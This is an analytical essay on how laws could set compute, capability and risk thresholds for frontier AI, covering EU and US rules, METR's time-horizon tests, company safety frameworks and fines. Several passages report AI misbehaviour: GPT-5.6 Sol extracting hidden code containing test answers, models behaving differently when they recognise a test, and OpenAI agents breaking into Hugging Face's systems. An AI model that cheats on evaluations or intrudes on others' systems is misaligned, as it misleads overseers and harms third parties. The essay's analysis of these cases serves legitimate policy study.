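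European governments mostly discuss raising the 10^25 threshold. France and Germany have pushed for a higher figure to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who has repeatedly warned of catastrophic risks, supports revising it. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that in April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, but the Commission had not committed to a change.

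The Commission can change the threshold without a new law from the European Parliament. It made reviewing the threshold a priority for 2026 but gave less priority to the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). That is a pity, because those criteria would let it designate a dangerous model below the threshold. In California, a state department will recommend updates each year, but only the legislature can adopt them.

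### Computation that the total misses

When lawmakers first proposed compute thresholds, about 99 percent of a model's training compute went into pre-training, the stage in which it learns to predict text from a huge collection. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model that had learned through trial and error to reason at length before answering. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers estimated that such later training used 10 to 20 percent of training compute, and they expected the share to grow.

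The European threshold includes this later training, but an operation in later training may add far more ability than one in pre-training. This also weakens the one-third rule for modified models. If a developer can turn a text predictor into a strong reasoner with 10 to 20 percent of the total training compute, another company could make a similar change without reaching a third.

Computation during use is harder to include. Running a dense model takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the 400-billion-parameter model needs 8 × 10^11 FLOP per token, or 8 × 10^14 for a short answer of 1,000 tokens. If the model reasons for a million tokens, the answer takes a thousand times as much computation and is often better, but the training total is the same.

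Developers can also train a smaller model on a larger one's output, which is called distillation. Suppose a company uses 4 × 10^24 FLOP to generate 5 trillion tokens of private training text with the 400-billion-parameter model, then another 9 × 10^23 to train a 30-billion-parameter model on that text. The European guidelines count both amounts, but not the 3.6 × 10^25 used to train the larger model. The new model's total is therefore 4.9 × 10^24, less than half the threshold, although it may have much of the larger model's ability.

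If a company distills its own large model into a smaller one, the duties that apply to the large model may still cover the smaller one, because the Commission treats a company's later development of a model as part of the same model. If a different company did the distillation, it would not have those duties unless the Commission designated its model.

Ball and Ramakrishnan cite OpenAI's o1-mini as an example of a small model with strong abilities. It outperformed many larger models at coding, but its training almost certainly took less than 10^26 operations. They also ask whether work lost when a training run crashes and restarts should count, and whether all of a model's computation becomes training if it keeps learning from its users. Their third question is whether the law should cover a model that is far cheaper to train because a covered model invented a better training method. Each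 state could answer these questions differently, so the same model might be a frontier model in New York but not in Illinois.

The public usually cannot check these totals for closed models. Developers of the leading closed models of 2026 have not published the parameter and token counts needed for a reliable estimate. A European regulator receives the company's figure, to two significant digits, and an explanation of how the company calculated it, but journalists and independent researchers can only guess which models are above 10^25 or 10^26. This is a problem for enforcement, because companies have a reason to choose the counting method that puts them just below the threshold, and outsiders would not notice the kind of bunching that French tax returns reveal.

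### Compute compared with plutonium

Scher and colleagues compare the monitoring of chips to the IAEA's safeguards on nuclear material. Some features carry over better than others.

| Feature | Plutonium and highly enriched uranium | AI chips and training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Every nuclear weapon requires one or the other | Leading models require a great deal, but nobody knows the minimum for a dangerous one |
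| Amount required | Physics sets a floor | Better methods keep reducing it |
| Measurement | Inspectors can weigh the stock | Inspectors can count chips, but must reconstruct past computation from records |
| Copying | Impossible | Anyone with the finished model can copy it |
| Production | Specialised plants, mostly under state control | A few private companies for the most advanced chips |
| Peaceful use | Most reactors run on uranium that is unsuitable for a bomb | The same chips train new models and run existing ones |

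The largest difference between plutonium and a trained model is that the model can be copied. A bomb-maker who steals 8 kg of plutonium has enough for about one bomb, and the owner's stock is 8 kg smaller. The 400-billion-parameter model would take up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a portable drive. A thief who copies it leaves the original in place and skips the months of training. A limit on training compute does nothing about a dangerous model that already exists, which is why the MIRI paper calls for stopping before anyone trains one.

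Training compute is more like a nuclear test than a stock of plutonium, because nothing remains to weigh once the run is over. Inspectors could still keep accounts for a data centre by comparing the number of operations its chips could have performed with the number its owner declared. For example, a site with 100,000 H100s running at 40 percent of peak speed would perform about 1.2 × 10^27 operations in a year. If the accounts were uncertain by 1 percent, as at a plutonium plant, they could leave 1.2 × 10^25 operations unexplained, enough for twelve training runs at the treaty's limit. As with plutonium, inspectors would need other controls, such as cameras and slow connections between chips.

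AI chips are easier to control than plutonium in some ways. Their production is highly concentrated, and the largest data centres are too big to hide. The chips also last only a few years, whereas plutonium remains usable for thousands. If governments controlled the factories, a hidden stock of chips would gradually lose its value, unless research found ways to do more with the same chips.

### Compute as a first filter

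Training compute can be a useful threshold even if it is not a good measure of danger, because a company can estimate it before training begins, when a regulator can still intervene. Nobody can reliably predict a new model's abilities, so testing them has to wait until the model is at least partly trained. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit abilities directly and chose compute because it is available. The European Commission also calls compute an imperfect proxy, but the most suitable one at present, because it combines model size and the amount of data in a single number.

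A compute threshold exempts nearly everyone. A student or small business could not reach 10^25 floating-point operations by accident, so regulators can concentrate on a few companies and test their models more closely. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some paperwork, though in the EU, successfully rebutting the presumption that the model poses systemic risk can remove that requirement.

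A compute threshold used as a filter still has to catch the dangerous models, because later tests cannot help with a model that nobody examines. Distillation and more efficient training make it more likely every year that the threshold will miss one. The Commission's power to designate smaller models is therefore essential to the European approach. The three state laws define a frontier model by the 10^26 figure and are weaker because they lack such a power.

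Hernández warns in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* that companies would game compute caps. This is a much stronger objection to a limit on training compute than to a threshold that triggers legal duties. A company that stays below 10^26 operations to avoid publishing a safety framework gains little, but one that found a way to build a forbidden system with 9 × 10^23 operations would defeat the purpose of MIRI's treaty.

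### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan would attach the duties to the developer. The duties could apply once a company's total yearly spending on AI research and development, or on computing power, passed a threshold. The company would then be covered whether it spent the money on one large training run, many small ones or longer reasoning, and nobody would have to decide which operations belonged to which model. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American companies build frontier systems.

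They compare this with banking and insurance, where American law has long supervised companies whose risky products change quickly. Some AI risks also have little to do with any single model. An employee might sabotage a company's safety systems, or a spy might steal a method that makes training far cheaper. A law that covers the whole company can address both risks, and can apply during a model's training, when dangerous abilities may first appear.

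The state laws already apply a $500 million revenue test to a company, but only after one of its models has crossed 10^26 operations. Ball and Ramakrishnan would test the company's spending before considering its models. Their test would also cover a well-funded laboratory that sells nothing, which a revenue test misses.

A company could evade a spending threshold by moving research into a subsidiary or classifying it as something else, so the law would need rules for adding together the spending of related companies, like the French rules on economic and social units. More seriously, the threshold would miss a small group that found a way to build a dangerous system cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan do not claim that their approach should replace all others, and a regulator could keep a compute threshold or a power of designation to cover such groups.

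Their proposal is also less useful for a ban. Legislators can require companies that spend heavily to submit to inspection, but to write a ban they must specify what those companies may not do, which they can't determine from a company's budget.

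## Capability thresholds for AI

Two models trained with the same amount of computation can differ greatly in what they can do. A capability threshold is a level of tested or judged ability at which a model must meet stricter conditions, regardless of how its developer trained it. Hernández prefers capability thresholds to compute caps, and her examples in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* are self-replication, resource gathering and deception.

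AI companies have mostly set their own capability thresholds, and they test their own models against them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable without adequate safeguards (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, 2024).

### What the tests look for

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three kinds of ability. It deals only with "severe harm", meaning thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model that reaches High needs strong safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

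| Ability | OpenAI's lines | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | High: real help for a novice in making a known threat. Critical: helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or doing the whole job without people | Expert-written questions on each stage of the process, laboratory studies |
| Cyberattack | High: automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Critical: finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help | Benchmarks, expert-led attempts on real software |
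| AI research | High: as useful as a mid-career engineer for every researcher. Critical: fully automated research | Long software and research tasks |
| Self-replication and acquiring resources | None yet | Long software tasks, as indirect evidence |

The last row poses a problem for Hernández's argument. OpenAI puts self-replication, acquiring resources and resisting shutdown in a single "research category" without a threshold, because it considers the ways they could cause severe harm too poorly understood. It puts deception in another research category. OpenAI therefore had no threshold for the abilities she uses as examples, whereas the nuclear negotiators she admires started with materials that physicists understood well.

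Evaluators often fall back on a general capability score. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little risk of "rogue replication". Its evidence included the length of the software tasks the model could complete and the absence of risky changes to how OpenAI had trained it. Task length is sensible evidence for a weak model, since a system that can't complete an afternoon's programming probably can't run its own servers, but it is much less informative about the risk from a strong model.

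The biological threshold is difficult to apply for a different reason: it requires a comparison. OpenAI asks how much the model adds to the tools a novice could already use in 2021. Suppose researchers give 40 novices a harmless laboratory task, and 4 of the 20 with the model complete it, compared with 1 of the 20 without. If the model made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least that large in its favour about one time in six. A larger study would settle the question but take months, and by then the company might have a newer model.

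People could also disagree about how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a system must be to count as "hardened". *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes the High threshold for cyberattacks as vague and the Critical threshold as extremely high.

### From a score to a finding

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", scores suggesting that a model may have reached High or Critical capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the scores with other evidence and can ask for deeper studies. Top management then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. The framework calls this "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", which in legal terms is a standard, with test scores as part of the evidence.

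Interpreting a test result requires judgement because the result depends on the tools, instructions and time that testers gave the model. OpenAI tries to test versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests, but it still treats each result as a lower bound on the model's capability because users may find better methods later. If a law set a passing score without also setting the test conditions, it would reward the company that tested the version most likely to refuse and gave it the fewest tools.

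A model may also have seen the answers in training, which testers call contamination. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026, scored 100 percent on a benchmark called ExploitBench. Because OpenAI worried about contamination, it built a new set from 20 serious flaws made public more recently, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra still did much better than its predecessor, and it used two previously unknown flaws. Models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, so a good result may not predict what they do elsewhere.

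A regulator can prove that a model has crossed a capability threshold much more easily than a developer can prove that it has not. If a model breaks into a fully updated browser, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the testers may have given up too early.

### An invented limit of 24 hours

Suppose a law forbids any model with a "50 percent time horizon" above 24 hours. METR uses this measure for software tasks. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains, it has nothing to do with how long the model runs. It is the time a human would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR times people on each task, runs the model on the same tasks and fits a curve, which one can write as

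*chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)*

where *t* is the human time, *h* the horizon and *b* a number for how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. A model with a horizon of 11.3 hours and *b* = 1 would succeed at about 92 percent of one-hour tasks and 32 percent of 24-hour tasks.

In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated such attempts.

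| Treatment of cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's normal practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | – |

Whether GPT-5.6 broke the law depends on how its test results are scored. With METR's normal scoring, the estimate is less than half the legal limit and about level with the earlier model Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. With either of the other two scoring methods, the estimate is well over the limit.

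No way of scoring a stolen answer is neutral. If the legislature worries about models that can do long stretches of software work, the attempt should count as a failure because it doesn't demonstrate that ability. For a legislature worried about models that get around restrictions, the theft is close to the behavior of concern, but counting it as a success also credits the model with a long piece of work it never did. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

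The burden of proof matters as much as the scoring, and could easily matter more than the choice of threshold. The intervals give very rough probabilities if we assume that the logarithm of the horizon follows a bell curve with a different width on each side of the estimate. The chance that the true horizon exceeds 24 hours is then about 12 percent if cheating counts as failure and about 90 percent if those attempts are discarded. A civil court that asks what is more likely than not would clear OpenAI in the first case and find against it in the second. A criminal court would probably acquit in both. But if the law required the developer to show that its model's horizon was below 24 hours, OpenAI would fail even with the most favourable scoring, because that interval extends to 40 hours.

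METR considers none of the figures robust. It relied instead on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and had not reached OpenAI's Critical level for AI research. This is a reasonable expert opinion, but in court the opposing lawyer would point out that some of the evidence for it came from the defendant.

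The intervals are so wide partly because the test is running out of hard tasks. METR's suite has more than 100 tasks, which take people from a few minutes to about a day. If a model solves nearly all of them, too few failures remain to show where its ability ends, and the curve could cross the halfway mark almost anywhere. An interval can therefore extend to 11,400 hours, over five years of full-time work. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a weaker model, METR estimated 2 hours and 42 minutes, with an interval of 75 to 350 minutes. A court could say confidently that this model was below 24 hours. But the measurement is poor for models near the invented limit, which are the only ones likely to end up in court.

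Longer tasks would help, but people would first have to complete them to establish how long they take. If three people each completed ten 270-hour tasks, they would need 8,100 hours in total, or about four years of full-time work. An error allowance, like the one German police apply to speed readings, would have to be very large. To cover the upper end of METR's narrowest interval, the law would have to treat a measured 11.3 hours as possibly 40 hours.

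### How much risk is too much

A capability threshold also doesn't explain why the figure should be 24 hours rather than 12. Koessler and colleagues would justify the choice with a risk threshold, which sets the highest acceptable probability of a stated harm. A law might require, for instance, that a model not raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by more than a certain number of percentage points.

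Regulators in other dangerous industries use numerical risk thresholds. Under American aviation guidance, failures that prevent a safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than 1 in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators call a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million a year. Between those levels, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

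These figures can be roughly applied to existential risk. Extinction would kill everyone, so a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 would by itself expose each person to the level of risk that British regulators call unacceptable. Over a century, that chance adds up to about 1 percent, while a yearly chance of 1 in a million adds up to about 0.01 percent. Even the stricter figure seems generous, because regulators usually want lower probabilities when one accident could kill many people, and extinction would also rule out all later generations.

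Nuclear regulators use risk targets that can be checked against experience. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set the goal that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1 percent to a nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. An increase that small can't be observed, so the commission's staff work with a different target, a chance of serious core damage below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year. Power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years worldwide, and at least five have melted down, or about one per 4,000 reactor-years. On average, the world's reactors have therefore done worse than the American target.

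Nobody has a comparable record for AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 groups a year try to make a biological weapon, each with a 0.1 percent chance of success, and that a model raises each group's chance to 0.15 percent. The yearly chance of at least one success goes from 2.0 to 3.0 percent. If the law allowed an increase of up to half a percentage point, the model would be illegal. If only five groups were trying, the increase would be a quarter of a point and the same model would be legal. The developer can't know how many groups there are and has an incentive to assume there are few.

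Koessler and colleagues admit that estimates are this unreliable, and that a risk threshold could encourage artificially low ones. They still think companies should state one, because it makes it harder to decide what risk is acceptable only after seeing how profitable a model is. The risk threshold would help set capability thresholds, which would then guide most decisions. The American nuclear regulator similarly derives a target for core damage from an acceptable risk of death, though it has far better data. Compute would remain a first filter for choosing which models to test. A legislature that followed this advice would at least have to state publicly what chance of a catastrophe it was willing to accept.

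### OpenAI reaches its own Critical line

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September it concluded that Astra had reached that level. Two days later it released the model, describing it in its *Safety overview* (2026) as the most capable it had ever broadly deployed. OpenAI had set out in its framework in April 2025 what should happen in such a case.

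| What the framework provided | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | Announced a revision in August, but designated Astra under the 2025 version |
| Halt further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard | Paused the Astra work that did not meet stricter new controls and continued the rest |
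| Release only with safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm | Judged that Astra's safeguards did so, and at first limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group |

After its agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the largest planned run stayed on hold beyond those two weeks. The company restarted that run on 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical.

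It is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework required. OpenAI can argue that the required halt lasts only until it has specified suitable safeguards, and that it announced stricter controls on the same day as its first warning. The framework also lets OpenAI's leaders, advised by the Safety Advisory Group, decide whether safeguards are good enough. But "halt further development" sounds like a full stop, and OpenAI had expected to settle its approach to Critical models in advance. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework as its models approached the limits. At the end of September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its newer practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

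The less flattering reading fits the text better, but the threshold did have some effect. OpenAI tested the model, published a finding that was bad for business and delayed parts of its work. A company that cared only about its release date could have used the vague wording to find that Astra was merely High. OpenAI later held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its own safety standards (OpenAI, *Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026).

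A company that sets its own thresholds can also change or remove them. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework included a threshold for persuasion. Its Critical level described a model that could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. OpenAI dropped the category in 2025, arguing that it did not fit the new definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing. The framework also lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say publicly that it is doing so, must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and must stay more protective than the competitor.

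Such documents are starting to acquire legal force. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. For SB 53 and the European code of practice, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which includes the "relevant parts" of its approach. Its Preparedness Framework also contains practices that go beyond what the law requires. A company could use such a split to place its most demanding promises, including a promise to halt, in the document that a court is less likely to enforce.

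### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, pioneered capability-threshold policies. Early versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy tied specific safeguards to specific capabilities, and the company promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause alone when it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

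Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that a pause by one careful developer may not make anyone safer, because that developer would fall behind while others carried on and the least careful set the pace. The new version relies more on published plans and risk reports, and separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Critics reply that the pledge was valuable because it would bind Anthropic when keeping it became expensive. Anthropic already had strong rivals when it made the pledge, so competition was foreseeable. And if each company restrains itself only when the others do, no company has to act first.

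Both sides have a point, but Anthropic's argument supports a law, which would bind its competitors too, much better than it supports trusting its new policy. Since dropping the pledge, Anthropic has delayed the pre-training of new advanced models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), and the company described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. Without the pledge, however, outsiders can no longer demand such a delay.

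### One number for every laboratory

OpenAI has since similarly complained that it must make costly safety decisions without knowing whether others apply comparable standards. On 22 November, its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed a common measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. Its logarithm, the log-perplexity, is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, so lower values mean better predictions.

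OpenAI's figure fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to below 0.8 for recent models, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from about 37 to 45 percent. Models gained many new abilities over this seemingly small change.

As a threshold, perplexity has an advantage over training compute because it can reflect gains from more efficient training methods, which a compute total does not capture. It also has serious weaknesses, several of which Pachocki himself lists in Mint's *Explained*. Laboratories use different test texts and training data, so their scores are hard to compare. A perplexity score does not correspond to any particular danger. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

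In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that OpenAI's perplexity scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together, though almost three years of progress separate the models. A perplexity limit just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of that progress. Outsiders also can't check the published scores, since they come from OpenAI's internal code.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposes that developers cross successive capability thresholds only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards, with perplexity "used alongside other evaluations". The first threshold would concern whether people can still monitor what a model is doing. The proposal contains no number or date and leaves enforcement open. It does not promise a bright-line rule, since it says interpreting the standards will "inevitably require some degree of judgment".

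### The call for red lines

In September 2025 more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, backed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They urged governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on what AI must never do, with working enforcement. The organisers gave examples of prohibitions but left governments to negotiate the list.

Some of the examples concern uses, such as letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons, and others concern abilities or behaviour, such as a system copying itself without permission. A ban on a use is easier to draft because nobody has to measure how capable a model is before a government can promise not to connect it to its missiles. A ban on self-replication needs a test, an agreed setup and a passing score, so it runs into the difficulties METR had with GPT-5.6 Sol.

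Governments do not appear to have reached such an agreement by the start of December 2026, a month before the campaign's deadline. In September, OpenAI called for international standards with shared definitions of good evidence (Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*), and on 30 November it was still proposing principles for them. The deadline was probably never realistic for a treaty with inspections. The demand may still have been useful, because a government that rejects a particular list has to say which item it objects to.

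### Who would set, measure and revise the line

If a capability threshold became law, someone other than the developer would have to set it. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate body to set risk thresholds, because the risk falls on the public. A parliament could decide which harms count and what probability of them it will accept, and leave the tests to a specialised agency. The agency would need experts, most of whom work for AI companies or want to.

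Measuring a model's capabilities independently of the companies is harder, because they control the models. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement that let OpenAI's lawyers and press office review the report. METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions, but also that readers shouldn't mistake such an evaluation for formal oversight. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The agreements give these evaluators access to unreleased models, training data and staff.

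OpenAI's terms for Apollo are better than before. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove information because it is confidential, but not because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers how the removals affect its conclusions. However, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi considers the evaluators well chosen but their access short of what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September, when he spoke of matching Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. To support a legal finding, an evaluator would need a right of access that did not depend on the company's consent.

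People should be able to find out in advance what the law forbids, which is a reason to publish capability tests. But once the questions are public, they end up in training data, and the scores no longer reliably measure capability. Driving tests offer a workable compromise, in which everyone knows the rules and can practise on sample questions but the examiner keeps the actual paper secret.

An agency would also have to replace the tests as models outgrow them. Each replacement changes the threshold somewhat, even if the number stays the same, because a score of 24 hours on one set of tasks doesn't represent the same capability as 24 hours on another. The agency could run both the old and new tests on several models and publish how the scores correspond. If every replacement needed a new statute, the law would soon rely on a test that every new model passes.

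Strict liability is a poor fit for breaches of a capability threshold because a developer learns what a model can do only by building and testing it, whereas a holder of plutonium can weigh its stock before acquiring more. If merely possessing a model above the threshold were an offence, careful testing would produce evidence against the company that did it, which would give companies a reason to test less. The law could instead require developers to test at fixed points during training, report the results within a few days, and stop once the score passes the threshold. A judge could then establish whether the company had tested, reported and stopped without having to decide whether the model's true time horizon was 11 hours or 71.

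## Fines and stop orders before any harm occurs

A developer that skips a required safety test, or keeps training after the law told it to stop, has broken a rule even if nobody gets hurt. The usual sanction is a fine. In 1968 the economist Gary Becker set out when a fine deters someone who cares only about money:

*chance of paying the fine × size of the fine > gain from the breach*

Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year, or 15 million euros if that is more. For a company with a turnover of 30 billion euros, the maximum fine is 900 million. Suppose this company could release a model two months early by skipping a required evaluation, and would make an extra 1.5 billion in profit. If the Commission always imposed the maximum fine and the company kept the profit,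 it would still gain 600 million euros by skipping the evaluation.

| Chance of a fine | Expected fine | Fine needed to outweigh the gain | As a share of turnover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | €900 million | €1.5 billion | 5% |
| 50% | €450 million | €3 billion | 10% |
| 10% | €90 million | €15 billion | 50% |

Skipping the evaluation is more profitable in every row of the table, even when the fine is certain, because a fine of 3% of annual turnover equals only about 11 days of sales.

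These assumptions mostly exaggerate the deterrent. Authorities rarely impose the maximum, and appeals take years. If the company's money earns 10 percent a year, a fine of 900 million paid after five years costs it about 560 million today. Basing the maximum on the previous year's turnover also helps a fast-growing company. If its sales had just tripled from 10 billion to 30 billion, the maximum would be 300 million. But the formula leaves out customers who avoid a company after a scandal, and managers who obey the law without calculating whether breaking it would be profitable.

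Governments can also raise the chance of catching a breach by hiring inspectors or protecting whistleblowers. Increasing the chance of a fine from 10 to 20 percent deters a company as much as doubling the fine. But if a company would gain more from a breach than the largest fine the law allows, a higher chance of being fined won't deter it.

### Gains that no fine can match

For the most advanced AI, the gain from breaking a rule could be enormous. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (Associated Press, 2026) includes a critic's description of the companies' "$10 trillion mission to create superintelligence". Suppose a company values success at $10 trillion and thinks that breaking a rule would raise its chance of success by one percentage point. Breaking the rule is then worth $100 billion to the company. If it has a 50 percent chance of having to pay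 the fine, the fine would have to exceed $200 billion to deter it. Few companies could pay that much, and if the system escaped human control, there might be nobody left to collect the fine.

A licensing requirement lets the authority refuse permission before the dangerous work starts. It also makes a breach easier to prove, because the authority only has to show that the company had no licence or broke one of its conditions. Suspending a licence can cost the company far more than a fine. If the company in the example had to stop all sales for two months, it would lose 5 billion euros in turnover. But licensing causes delays, and established companies may gain influence over conditions that their smaller rivals must also meet.

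US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have proposed making developers submit their most powerful models for federal testing before release, with daily fines for those that refuse (Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). Representative Pramila Jayapal would go further. She would require AI companies to hold federal charters that they must renew every ten years, and would let federal inspectors order emergency shutdowns (Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?*, 2026).

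An injunction is a court order that requires a particular company to do something or to stop doing it. If the company ignores the order, the judge can impose daily fines that keep growing and can jail the people responsible. Injunctions work only if the authority already knows about the project, so they can supplement inspections but not replace them.

Personal liability punishes the people who made the decision. Shareholders bear the cost of a corporate fine, while a manager who skipped a test may have earned a bonus for releasing the product early. A company can sometimes reimburse an executive's fine, but the executive has to serve a prison sentence personally. The threat of prison also gives engineers a strong reason to refuse an illegal instruction. But courts require strong proof before they jail anyone, and managers who fear prosecution may avoid putting their concerns in writing.

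### The precedents for punishment without fault

Hernández claims in *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* that export control, data protection and product liability laws already punish dangerous precursors without proof of fault.

Under American export control law, the government can impose a civil penalty on a company that exports restricted goods without a licence. It does not have to prove that the company was careless or knew it was breaking the law. In 2023 the hard-drive maker Seagate agreed to pay $300 million for selling more than 7 million drives, worth about $1.1 billion, to the Chinese company Huawei. Seagate said it had believed the sales were legal. The Commerce Department did not have to disprove this or show that the drives had caused any harm.

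Seagate should have known about the rule, though, since its two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei. The case shows that the government can fine a company without proving fault, but it isn't evidence that careful companies often receive large fines. The penalty was more than twice Seagate's profit from the sales, by the department's estimate. Under Becker's condition, a fine of exactly twice the profit deters only if the chance of paying it is above one half. Criminal penalties for export offences, which include up to 20 years in prison, require proof that the person acted wilfully.

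European data protection law is a weaker precedent. The Berlin data protection authority fined the property company Deutsche Wohnen about 14.5 million euros for keeping tenants' personal data longer than necessary. In December 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in that case (C-807/21) that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. Negligence is a form of fault, so this is not strict liability, though Hernández is right that the authority doesn't have to prove intent or wait for a data leak.

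The practical difference is smaller than it sounds. The court held that a company can be at fault if it could not have been unaware that its conduct broke the rules, whether or not it realised this. The authority also does not have to identify a manager who knew. A large company with a legal department will rarely avoid a finding of fault under this test.

Product liability needs no fault, but it does need damage first.

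American food law has a better example for Hernández's argument than either of her European ones. In the early 1970s, inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse belonging to the supermarket chain Acme Markets. A jury convicted the chain's president, John Park, although he had delegated the cleaning and prosecutors did not have to prove that anyone had fallen ill. He was responsible because he had the authority to prevent the problem, and he was fined $250. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction in 1975 but left a defence for executives who were powerless to prevent a violation.

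So Hernández's claim holds for parts of American law, but she presents it as more general than it is. A European legislature that imposed large fines on AI companies that were not at fault would go beyond her data protection example. It would have less trouble authorizing stop orders. A European data protection authority can order a company to stop processing data without first proving negligence, because the order protects people and does not punish the company.

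### Punishing a careful company

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that the state should punish only people who had the capacity and a fair opportunity to obey the law. Suppose two laboratories follow the same careful procedures, but a rare software fault causes one of them to exceed a legal limit. Fining that laboratory would punish it for bad luck. If this happens often, a conviction also loses its stigma, because people no longer take it as a sign of bad conduct.

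Supporters of strict liability reply that nobody has to build frontier AI. A company that chooses to build it can read the rules in advance, leave a safety margin and set aside money for mistakes. It also has the records of its precautions, which a prosecutor would struggle to obtain. If the prosecutor had to prove carelessness, a company would benefit from keeping poor records.

This reply is convincing for corporate fines but much less so for prison. The Supreme Court of Canada has drawn a similar distinction. In a 1978 pollution case involving the city of Sault Ste. Marie, it held that for many regulatory offences the prosecutor has to prove only the breach, and the defendant can avoid conviction by proving that it took all reasonable care. In 1985 the court ruled against a law that imposed at least seven days in jail for driving while suspended, even on drivers who didn't know about the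 suspension.

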